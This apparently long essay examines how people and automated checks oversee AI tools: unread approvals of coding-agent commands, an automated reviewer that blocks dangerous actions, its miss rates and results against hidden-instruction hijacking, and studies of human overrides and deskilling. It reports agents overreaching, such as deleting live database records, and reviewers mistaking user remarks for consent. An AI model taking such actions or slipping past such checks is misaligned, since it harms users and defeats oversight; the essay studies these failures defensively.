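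The second study compared three kinds of shorter record, including a flowchart of the agent's steps and a checklist of requirements for the answer. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart and 65% with the checklist, although the tasks differed between the displays. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process, but a process that looks reasonable can still contain a bad step.

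For the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer did so in 230 seconds on average, down from 271. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%, and participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6.

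With so few participants, a modest improvement in accuracy could have gone undetected. The tasks also involved finding answers on websites, such as ticket prices, whereas programmers can check an agent's work by running tests. But these participants spent almost four minutes on each answer and had nothing else to do, which is more attention than a permission request usually gets. Inattention explains only some of the missed errors. People miss the rest because it is hard to reconstruct what an agent did, and better habits alone would not remove that difficulty.

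### An automated reviewer becomes the default

Anthropic responded with auto mode, which hands most approvals to a separate AI model. This model examines actions that could do real damage and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve them. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system returns to manual approval.

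On 14 August 2026, this became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. A later version extended it to every plan (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026). Users can still choose manual approval.

In the study with 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer. Anthropic's figures also show how the two safeguards would have worked together:

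| Who stopped the dangerous command | Number of commands |
|---|---|
| Only the automated reviewer | 800 |
| Both the tester and the automated reviewer | 137 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Using both the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing. People might do better if they saw only the few requests that the automated reviewer found doubtful, but this experiment did not test that.

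The new default changed the rule to fit what people were already doing, as NASA did when it accepted more and more O-ring damage. But Anthropic also replaced the barrier that users had made ineffective with another one, and measured how much it caught. The change also altered what counts as a workaround. In July, a developer who let the agent act without asking was departing from the default. By September, a developer on the same plan could let it do so by leaving the settings alone, and was probably safer because of the automated reviewer.

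### What the automated reviewer misses

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, which is a reason to look closely at how it measured safety. People get more use from an agent that can work for hours unattended, and Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes.

One comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its rate would look lower even if the automated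 reviewer had prevented nothing.

Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. In one, 720 attempts to hijack its newest models with hidden instructions all failed in auto mode. The attempts consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each. If all 720 runs were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4%. If repeated runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the evidence is closer to 72 trials and the bound is about 4%. Without the automated reviewer, the models still fell for an average of only 0.09% of attacks, so the test provides little evidence of how much the reviewer adds.

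In an earlier test, Anthropic used 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached during an employee's session, and the automated reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

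Some of the 52 actions were in the sample because an employee had refused them, so attentive people do catch dangerous commands that an automated reviewer can miss. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Its August comparison was with typical users, who are much easier to outperform.

Performance also depends heavily on the kind of danger. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of an earlier version, found that it missed 81% of risky actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks, a very different workload from Anthropic's. Nobody has published a test of humans on the same tasks, so people might do better or worse.

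Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely. But he notes that the automated reviewer still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists hidden instructions. He would rather run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm, which would protect him even when he and the reviewer both miss something.

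For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions. This makes sense only if they read what they approve. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more unread approvals than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action.

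## Whether added checks and overrides catch the AI's errors

Safety-II depends on operators who notice and correct problems. With an AI tool, this means catching wrong outputs without changing many of the right ones. The healthcare studies that Clark and colleagues reviewed mostly recorded what people thought their workarounds achieved. A better test compares operators' decisions with what later turned out to be correct.

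Overrides are easier to test this way than informal checks, because computer systems usually record them. The best early field studies are of statistical scoring tools, which are much simpler than today's AI models but also require operators to decide when to distrust them.

### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score for calls to its child-welfare hotline, whose staff decide which calls the county should investigate. The score, from 1 to 20, used county records to estimate how likely a child was to go into care or be the subject of another call. When the score for going into care reached 18, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

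The county later found that a technical fault had fed the model wrong data, often zeros in place of real entries. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment, comparing the score staff saw with the score the model should have produced across 11,802 calls.

Staff often made the right decision when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second.

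Staff did worse with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls the system flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. When scores were lower, they showed no clear tendency to discount inflated ones.

These results don't prove that anyone recognized an error. Staff who never looked at the score and judged each call from the conversation and the records would have produced a similar pattern. The share of the highest-risk calls that staff investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the county introduced the tool, so they did pay some attention to the score. But they investigated those calls about equally often whether the displayed score was right or far too low.

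De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. Staff could still open the underlying records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were wrong. They had also learned to do the job without a score, so they knew how to read those records. It is an open question whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. The study also treats the model's intended score as the correct one, so it tests whether staff compensated for bad data and provides little evidence about whether they could catch a mistake in the model itself.

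### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a much less encouraging result in the bail courts of a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The 62 judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 18% of 37,855 cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing.

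Nobody can count good and bad overrides directly, because a defendant in jail has no chance to miss a court date. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and lenient judges released the kind of defendant whom strict judges detained. The researchers used the outcomes of those releases to estimate what the detained defendants would have done if released. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, since a judge who releases fewer people will see less misconduct even without choosing them any better.

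On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides by flipping a coin. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The better judges had about as much experience as the weaker ones and overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an observer would have struggled to pick them out. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had allegedly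 committed a violent crime while on release.

The hotline and bail results are compatible because the hotline staff and the judges had different tasks. The staff had correct records when the tool was using wrong ones. The bail algorithm was working as designed, so the judges had to improve on a reasonable prediction, which is much harder. Both results suggest that an override helps when the operator has relevant information that the tool lacks and uses it well.

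### Doctors who kept the wrong advice

More recent studies in medicine also find that people are poor at separating good AI advice from bad. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined an AI adviser at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Clinicians could press a button to have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, comment on their patient notes. A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations.

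The panel judged that the AI had given harmful advice in 115 cases. The clinicians followed it at least partly in 67 of these (58%), but they took up only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk in their own notes. They changed nothing in 62% of consultations, which could be mistaken for healthy scepticism if seen without the other figures.

Inertia may explain much of the difference. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases of harmful advice, most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician could follow such advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice meant changing the plan. The reviewers worked from written notes and could not know what the clinicians were thinking. They found no patient harmed by the AI's advice. Still, clinicians who keep to their first plan are not checking the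 AI, even if the log records that they often disregarded it.

Doctors can also make errors by overriding the AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), doctors diagnosed ear images, saw the AI's diagnosis, and could then change their own. Their first answer differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these, and were then right 96% of the time. In the other 104, they rejected the AI's answer, and their final answer was right 32% of the time.

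Senior residents and professors who rejected the AI's answer were right in 25 of 56 cases, which is less than half but better than the 8 of 48 for junior residents. The AI wasn't necessarily right in the rest, since a doctor and an AI can both misdiagnose the same ear. Across all the assessments, doctors corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's answer and made 46 new ones. Because the tool was so accurate on these images, encouraging more overrides would probably have made the diagnoses worse.

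### Why an override rate shows nothing on its own

Some arithmetic explains why people who override equally often can get such different results. Suppose an AI tool gives the wrong yes-or-no answer in a fraction p of cases. An operator reverses a fraction r of its answers, and a share v of those reversals correct a real error. The error rate afterwards is

p − rv + r(1 − v) = p + r(1 − 2v)

The operator improves on the tool only if v, the share of overrides that are right, is greater than one half. The override rate, r, affects only the size of the improvement or harm. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers, 100 of which the tool gets wrong.

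| Operator | Wrong answers reversed | Right answers reversed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides 100 answers with good judgement | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Overrides 100 answers at random | 10 | 90 | 180 |

The last two operators have the same override rate of 10%, yet one removes most of the errors and the other nearly doubles them.

The threshold of one half applies only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If failing to investigate a child at risk is ten times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, overrides in favour of investigating are worthwhile if more than one in eleven is right. The relative harm of the two mistakes therefore affects how an organization should judge its operators, but the organization still needs to know v.

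People nevertheless treat the override rate as a measure of success. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (2025) presents a scoring framework that cut clinicians' override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%, and reports this as better alignment between the AI and clinicians. The AI's advice may have become more useful, but the rate would also have fallen if clinicians had stopped overriding wrong advice.

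A high override rate can make people seem better at catching the AI's errors than they are, because those who resist bad advice may be resisting all advice. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed five experiments with 1,074 participants in total. In one, 244 people made 24 judgements about art, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong five times. On those five, the bad advice cut their accuracy from 51% to 34%. The people who best resisted the bad advice tended to do worse on the other 19, where the AI was right. The correlation was −0.42, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 no relationship.

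In a similar experiment, 223 people who averaged more than 15 years' experience in dermatology judged skin images. The trade-off between individuals was weaker, but as a group they rarely changed their answers, whether the AI was right or wrong. They kept a correct first answer about 85% of the time when the AI was wrong, and switched from a wrong first answer only about 10% of the time when the AI was right. For the art judgements, the figures were 67% and 31%. Each participant in these two experiments saw only five misleading cases, which is too few to rank individuals by their scores.

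People adjust slowly when a tool gets worse. In a chess experiment that Liu reanalysed, an AI adviser's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% after 20 rounds. The share of people's final moves that were good fell from 70% to 21% over the next five rounds, and recovered only to 33% in the five after that. The quality of their first choices, made before they saw the advice, did not collapse in the same way, so they still had the skill to do better, but the AI's advice led them to choose worse moves.

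In another of the experiments, a tutorial helped people estimate their own performance on logic questions more accurately, but they did no better on the questions where the AI misled them. To find out whether its operators' overrides work, an organization has to establish the right answer for a sample of cases, including cases where the operator agreed with the AI.

### Whether unaided skill lasts

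Verification capacity is the ability to detect a given kind of error without the automated tool's help. Allegheny County's hotline staff had it when they began using the score because they had already done the job without one. If using a tool weakens that ability, a study of experienced staff in the tool's first year will overestimate how well staff catch errors later.

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI tools mark possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the study included only colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth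 that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was observational, so a change in the patients, the season or something else at the centres may account for part of the fall, although it remained after a statistical adjustment. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site, Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it.

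A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who stopped using an AI tool for colonoscopy. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of the tool, and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of procedures before they had the tool and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last.

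Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of attention from regular use might fade after doctors stop using the tool. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to rely on the tool, which had not improved their results.

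But the trial doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 procedures or fewer in the final phase, and all seven were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady and which prompted an editorial titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. A hospital therefore has no good basis for assuming that its doctors will keep or lose their unaided skill, and would have to test them without the tool.

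### How a better tool can leave people less prepared

Skill also depends on how much practice an organization is willing to pay for. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization that uses human reviewers and an automated checker to find errors. Keeping the reviewers in practice is expensive because they must do some work by hand that the AI could do faster. The organization chooses the amount of practice and training that minimizes the total of those costs and the expected harm from missed errors.

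The model uses a standard index called d′ (pronounced "d-prime") for how well people can tell faulty work from sound work:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of errors they flag, the false-alarm rate is the share of sound work they flag by mistake, and z converts each percentage into a position on the normal curve. When sources of evidence are independent, their contributions to the square of d′ add up:

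d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

In the example, the baseline of 0.25 represents what people could detect without training in the task, and the false-alarm rate is 5%. With a weak checker that contributes 2.25, the organization maintains human skill at 5.12. Together with the baseline, these total 7.62, which corresponds to detecting 86.8% of errors. With a strong checker that contributes 16, the organization lets skill fall to 0.48, but the total rises to 16.73, which corresponds to detecting 99.3%.

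If the checker then stops working, the first organization has 5.37 left and detects 75.0% of errors. The second has 0.73 left and detects 21.5%, not far above the 12.6% that people with no training in the task would detect.

| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
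| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation with assumed costs, not from real workplaces. In the model, people lose skill even though nobody is careless, which adds to the usual warnings about complacency. The organization bears the full cost of every error and foresees the loss of skill. It cuts practice because, on an ordinary day with a strong checker, a little more human skill would prevent very few errors.

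That choice can be reasonable. Over a long period in which the checker sometimes works and sometimes fails, the organization with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%. During failures alone, the organization with the strong checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. If errors are no more common or harmful during a failure than at other times, the strong checker is the better choice. The advantage could disappear if a software change both disabled the checker and introduced new errors.

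The recovery in the table starts immediately because the organization knows its checker has failed. An AI tool can also fail silently, for example by missing a type of error it used to catch, and then nobody would start retraining. Even when the failure is obvious, retraining takes time. In Gan and Gan's example, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay above the required skill level until then, the organization has to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times, that level.

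The organization with the strong checker could also protect itself during a failure by having reviewers flag work more readily. If they flagged 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the organization would initially detect 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. This would cause a lot of needless delay, which may be acceptable for a few days.

The model's main result depends on the checker substituting for human skill, so that a better checker makes skill less useful from day to day. Some tools instead make skill more useful by giving an expert more to interpret. Training exercises may also replace the practice that routine work used to provide. The model leaves out automation bias, the tendency to miss what an automated aid fails to flag and to follow its wrong advice, which would reduce detection even while the checker was working.

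### Supervising AI agents

People who supervise AI agents may lose both their understanding of the current job and their general skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more steps than a person can follow, at a speed that leaves little time for thought. The person also does less of the underlying work, so they get less practice and know less about the details. People then rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes.

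Mitchell and colleagues add that weak oversight could make later agents harder to oversee. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve any output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may favour agents that produce more of it, and the next reviewers will have even less reason to look closely.

Much of the evidence for the first part of this argument comes from older automation, chatbots and users' own accounts. This evidence makes a decline plausible but doesn't show how large or fast the decline is among people who supervise agents. The paper describes the feedback loop as a possibility and has not measured it.

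One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorize as they happen. This difference explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't get better at it. Their stronger reply is that agents may change faster than people can learn their weaknesses.

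They propose many remedies, such as having operators record their own view before seeing the AI's, work regularly without AI, and review output containing errors the organization has planted. They would also watch for operators who disagree with an agent less and less, which may be a sign of fatigue. Falling disagreement is as ambiguous as any other override rate, so planted errors are the better test.

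### What an informal check needs

An informal check needs some independence from the tool, because it cannot catch an error it shares. If two checks each catch 60% of errors and fail for unrelated reasons, together they catch 84%. If both rely on the same faulty source, the total stays at 60%. This can easily happen when an operator asks a second AI model to confirm the first one's answer and both models used the same incorrect reference. The hotline staff in Allegheny County could make up for wrong scores because the records they opened did not pass through the faulty software.

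Independent information is not enough to make overrides reliable. Most of the bail judges had facts that the algorithm lacked, yet they made worse decisions than it did. One likely reason is that judges get so little feedback. A judge who detains someone never finds out whether that person would have come to court, so the judge can't tell a mistaken detention from a correct one. Many operators who override an AI tool also lack feedback, because nobody checks afterwards whether the AI's answer would have been better.

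Planted errors can supply the missing feedback, but the test has to be fairly large. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 sound cases are enough to distinguish a team that detects half of the errors from one that detects 90%, but not to reveal a gradual loss of skill from one period to the next. The test also covers only the kinds of error its designers thought to include.

Finally, the operator needs practice at the task itself. The hypothetical pharmacist who works out every child's dose from scratch gets this practice from the check. A colleague who only judges whether the AI's dose seems about right gets much less, and may not notice the difference until the tool is unavailable. The skills involved may also be the kind that fade first. Gan and Gan cite research showing that people lose unused mental skills faster than physical ones, and that airline pilots who rely on automation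 retain the physical skills of manual flight better than the mental ones.

Some industries' regulators require a minimum amount of practice. An American nuclear reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence, and an airline pilot has to complete three take-offs and landings every 90 days. Encouraging practice is weaker than requiring it. The Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency could not tell how often they did. Informal checks usually have no required minimum of practice and no record of it. They may work well for years because the people doing them learned the job before the AI arrived, then deteriorate as those people retire, while the procedure and the number of people who say they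 check stay the same.

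## Criteria for telling the two apart

An organization cannot tell adaptation from drift by how a workaround looks, because an informal check that has stopped working can look the same as one that still works. Nor can it tell them apart by asking whether the operator meant well or whether anything has gone wrong so far, though people often ask both questions.

### Good intentions and good results

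Most people who work around a rule mean well. Debono and colleagues describe nurses who use workarounds to be a "good nurse", and Barkett and colleagues stress that the normalization of deviance "does not require villains".

People trying to improve safety can still cause a disaster. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the psychologist Reason recounts that the operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986 were testing a safety device meant to power the emergency cooling pumps during a power cut, for the two or three minutes before the diesel generators took over. To keep the test going, the operators shut down one safety system after another, and the reactor exploded. Their intentions matter in deciding how much to blame them, but would not have helped anyone predict the explosion.

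Good results are no better as a criterion. James Reason thinks the Chernobyl operators had probably broken rules before without consequences. Such a record rules out only fairly high rates of failure, and people who have normalized a risk usually have one.

Six other questions are more useful, although each gives the wrong answer in some cases:

1. **Safeguards:** Does the practice add or remove a safeguard?
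2. **Hazards:** Does a hazard analysis show that it stays within safe limits?
3. **Evidence:** What supports it besides the absence of harm?
4. **Visibility:** Can those responsible for the system see it and learn from it?
5. **Limits:** Is it an exception with a reason, or a routine whose limits keep widening?
6. **Reversibility:** Can anyone undo its effects, and who bears the risk?

No single source sets out all six questions. Lichtner and Dowding (2022), in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, state the question about safeguards, but only for one hospital technology. Leveson states the question about hazards for engineered systems in general. The other four are a synthesis of observations from sociology, hospital research and safety engineering, reworded as questions about a particular workaround.

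### Whether it adds or removes a safeguard

Lichtner and Dowding distinguish workarounds that "nullify" the protection barcode scanning gives from those that leave it intact. They divide that protection into four parts:

- The nurse confirms that the barcode belongs to the patient, for example by asking for a name and date of birth.
- The nurse scans it to open the right record.
- The nurse scans the medicine to compare it with the prescription.
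- The nurse does all this for one patient at a time, before giving the medicine, and pays attention to any alerts.

A workaround that omits any part of the check removes the protection. Suppose a patient's wristband has come off. A nurse who confirms with the patient that the band is theirs and then scans it has departed from the procedure but kept every part of the check. A nurse who instead selects the patient's record on the screen has omitted part of the check, even if the patient gets the right medicine.

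This approach considers what a procedure is for, so it also applies to AI tools. A coding agent's permission request is useful because it shows the developer a command in time to refuse it. The hypothetical developer who approves requests without reading them still completes the procedure but loses that protection.

However, keeping every safeguard does not guarantee safety. Doctors sometimes enter a prescription in the wrong patient's record. All the barcodes then match, and a nurse who follows the procedure will give the wrong medicine unless they know the patient well enough to question it.

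Following the safety procedure is occasionally the dangerous choice. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, emergency procedures required the crew to gather near the top. A fireball engulfed that area more than an hour later, and most of those who had obeyed died. Some divers ignored the procedures, climbed down and reached a rescue boat.

Reason uses the case to argue that neither following nor breaking a rule is good or bad in itself. The case is a weak argument for ignoring safeguards in general, because few people can tell in advance when a rule is wrong. Reason's impression is that even the best trouble-shooters get it right only about half the time.

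### Whether it stays within safe limits

In Leveson's view, variation in how people work matters for safety only when it goes outside safe boundaries. Engineers look for those boundaries through hazard analysis:

1. The people with a stake in the system decide which losses are unacceptable.
2. Analysts identify the hazards, meaning states of the system that can lead to those losses.
3. They work out how each hazard could arise, including under the worst conditions.

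Designers use the results to eliminate the hazard if possible, or otherwise to make it rarer. Limiting the damage comes last, though it is often worth doing as well. For example, a hospital worried about someone connecting a feeding tube to the wrong line can buy feeding tube connectors that do not fit other lines. If that costs too much, it can write rules about connecting tubes, or give staff a way to spot and reverse a wrong connection.

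The same method applies to the hypothetical clerk who enters a false value to get a result from an AI tool. An unacceptable loss might be a family going without help it is entitled to. The hazard is a decision based on information nobody has verified. The analyst would ask whether the field affects the result, whether other offices reuse the record, and whether anyone later corrects it. If the field only determines the language of a letter, the false entry may do little harm. If it records the family's income, the workaround is dangerous. An analyst can therefore find a practice acceptable or dangerous whether or not it breaks a rule.

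The main weakness is that analysts can miss a hazard or fail to notice that conditions have changed. The nurse in Leveson's example who left out a medicine before surgery was doing nothing unsafe until the hospital introduced an operation that required it. The hospital found the causes only after the third such incident. AI tools can change with every update, so an analysis of a workaround can go out of date even if the operator does nothing differently.

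Leveson also acknowledges that people usually discover where a boundary lies only by crossing it, which makes it hard to be sure that a practice has stayed inside. A hazard analysis can only estimate the boundary, so it makes sense to keep some distance from that estimate.

This analysis is also expensive. Leveson wants safety specialists to do it with frontline staff and managers, since nurses and doctors cannot be responsible for anticipating every hazard. An office with dozens of small workarounds cannot commission a full analysis of each, so it has to start with those that could cause serious losses.

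### What supports it besides the absence of harm

Doctors sometimes prescribe an approved medicine for a condition it was not approved to treat. Leveson argues that a good result in one patient does not prove that this use is safe, and that only carefully controlled studies can provide high assurance. She does not conclude that doctors should always wait for such studies, since withholding treatment also has risks.

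Testing a workaround for an AI tool with planted errors or a sample of outputs with known answers would provide useful evidence, because the workaround could fail the test. A lack of reported problems is much weaker evidence, especially when nobody has a reliable way to report them.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. According to Reason, the ship relied on negative reporting, meaning the master assumed the doors were shut unless somebody said otherwise. Managers had refused to pay for warning lights showing the position of the doors. After the disaster, the company fitted them to its other ferries for a few hundred pounds each. A manager who assumes that an AI tool works because nobody has complained is also relying on negative reporting.

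People often don't complain when AI fails. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used an AI model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model identified some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Most conversations consisted of a single request, which left little opportunity to object. In longer conversations, the share of failures with no overt sign fell to 50%.

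Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the original requests. The models failed much less often, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The second finding is less informative than the first, because the users never saw the new answers and so could not have objected to them.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents involving AI, found a similar pattern. In 114 of the 152 incidents where the AI had little autonomy, the error was in output that looked correct. In every incident, people had failed to repair or recover from an error, so the sample probably overrepresents errors that are hard to see.

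The evidence must concern the relevant risk. A developer can in good faith cite a successful test that could never have exposed the defect, as many participants did in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

### Whether those responsible can see it

Even a workaround that protects people may prevent an organization from learning. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) spent 239 hours observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals. Of the 194 failures they recorded, 28 were errors and 166 were problems that got in the way of the work, such as missing supplies or information.

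For 93% of the problems, nurses did what they needed to continue caring for the patient, without telling anyone or looking into the cause. One nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, including extra sets for colleagues. The nurse's patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen and the people who supplied it did not find out about the shortage.

Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem solving. Second-order problem solving also addresses the cause, and they counted any response that drew attention to the problem. Only 7% of responses met even that generous standard. In one case, a nurse from intensive care had left a sleeping child on a specialized bed in another ward. The ward nurse returned the bed, as most would have done, but also called the intensive-care manager to explain the mistake and prevent a repeat. The ward nurse began the call by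 saying that they did not want to get anyone into trouble.

The nurses who kept quiet were not careless. Nine out of ten of those observed for a whole shift worked unpaid overtime, averaging 45 minutes. Hospitals expected nurses to solve problems themselves and gave them little spare time, and managers were often absent. In interviews, 70% said they believed their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions alone. Several also found it satisfying to work around an obstacle, which gave them another reason not to involve anyone else.

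Tucker and Edmondson call the result an illusory equilibrium. Each problem disappeared soon after it arose, so the ward seemed to be coping, but the causes remained and the effort wore people out. Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures the hospital could have fixed.

The study predates current AI tools, and about a third of the observation time was in one small hospital's intensive-care unit. An observer might also have missed a report that a nurse made later. But the researchers had chosen most of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so nurses elsewhere may have stayed silent at least as often.

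### How a successful workaround hides a fault

Digital systems make this problem worse because their faults are often hard to see. Jabin (2026), in *Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible*, argues that "successful adaptation can conceal underlying weaknesses in the system". When staff compensate for a poor design, managers see a working system and may take the lack of incidents as proof that it is safe.

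Jabin identifies four other things that hide faults:

- Automation shows people results without showing how the system produced them.
- Information is spread over several systems, so nobody sees all of it.
- Incident reports ask about distinct events, while a digital fault may develop gradually.
- Organizations assume that a system is under control once it is running and meets technical standards.

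For example, a laboratory result may pass slowly from one system to another, leaving older data on the doctor's screen. Care continues, and nobody notices the discrepancy until the patient gets worse.

In a companion paper, *Why digital health fails silently* (2026), Jabin describes how such a risk develops. It emerges when a system does not fit the work, and workarounds and informal checks can then conceal it. Because systems share data and settings, the risk may spread to many patients before anyone notices. The organization's ability to recover depends on how well it detects and responds to problems. When recovery is poor, staff invent more workarounds, which conceal the risk further.

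Both papers are theoretical and offer a plausible explanation of why faults persist, but neither measures how often workarounds hide them. Jabin notes that some digital faults are obvious as soon as a system is in use. The papers contain little about AI specifically, beyond the argument that its opacity could make faults harder to notice.

Studies of AI at work describe similar compensating labour. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) recounts research by Fox and colleagues at two sites where people worked with waste. They used "patchwork" to mean the human effort that fills the gap between what an AI system supposedly does and what it actually does. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024) gives examples of such work, including mopping up water left by an automatic floor cleaner and turning a bottle so that a recycling robot can pick it up. A manager who sees only clean floors and sorted bottles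 could easily overestimate what the machines can do.

When staff correct an AI tool's errors without reporting them, the tool can look much more reliable than it is. Suppose a tool suggests 10,000 doses and gets 1% of them wrong. A pharmacist catches 95 of the 100 errors and corrects them without telling anyone. If the hospital counts only the errors that reach patients, it sees five and concludes that the tool is wrong 0.05% of the time, which is one-twentieth of the true error rate. If the pharmacist caught 99 errors, the measured rate would be one-hundredth of the true rate.

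The more errors the pharmacist catches without logging them, the more misleading the hospital's figures become. The same practice can therefore be both adaptive and dangerous, because it protects 95 children but leaves figures that make the check look unnecessary. If the pharmacist logged the corrections, the hospital would count every error except the five that the check missed, and it could find those through reports of harm or an audit.

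A visible workaround can still be unsafe. NASA knew about the O-ring damage and accepted it. An organization that knows about a workaround must also interpret it correctly and be willing to act. One nurse told Tucker and Edmondson that colleagues used to suggest changes, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying".

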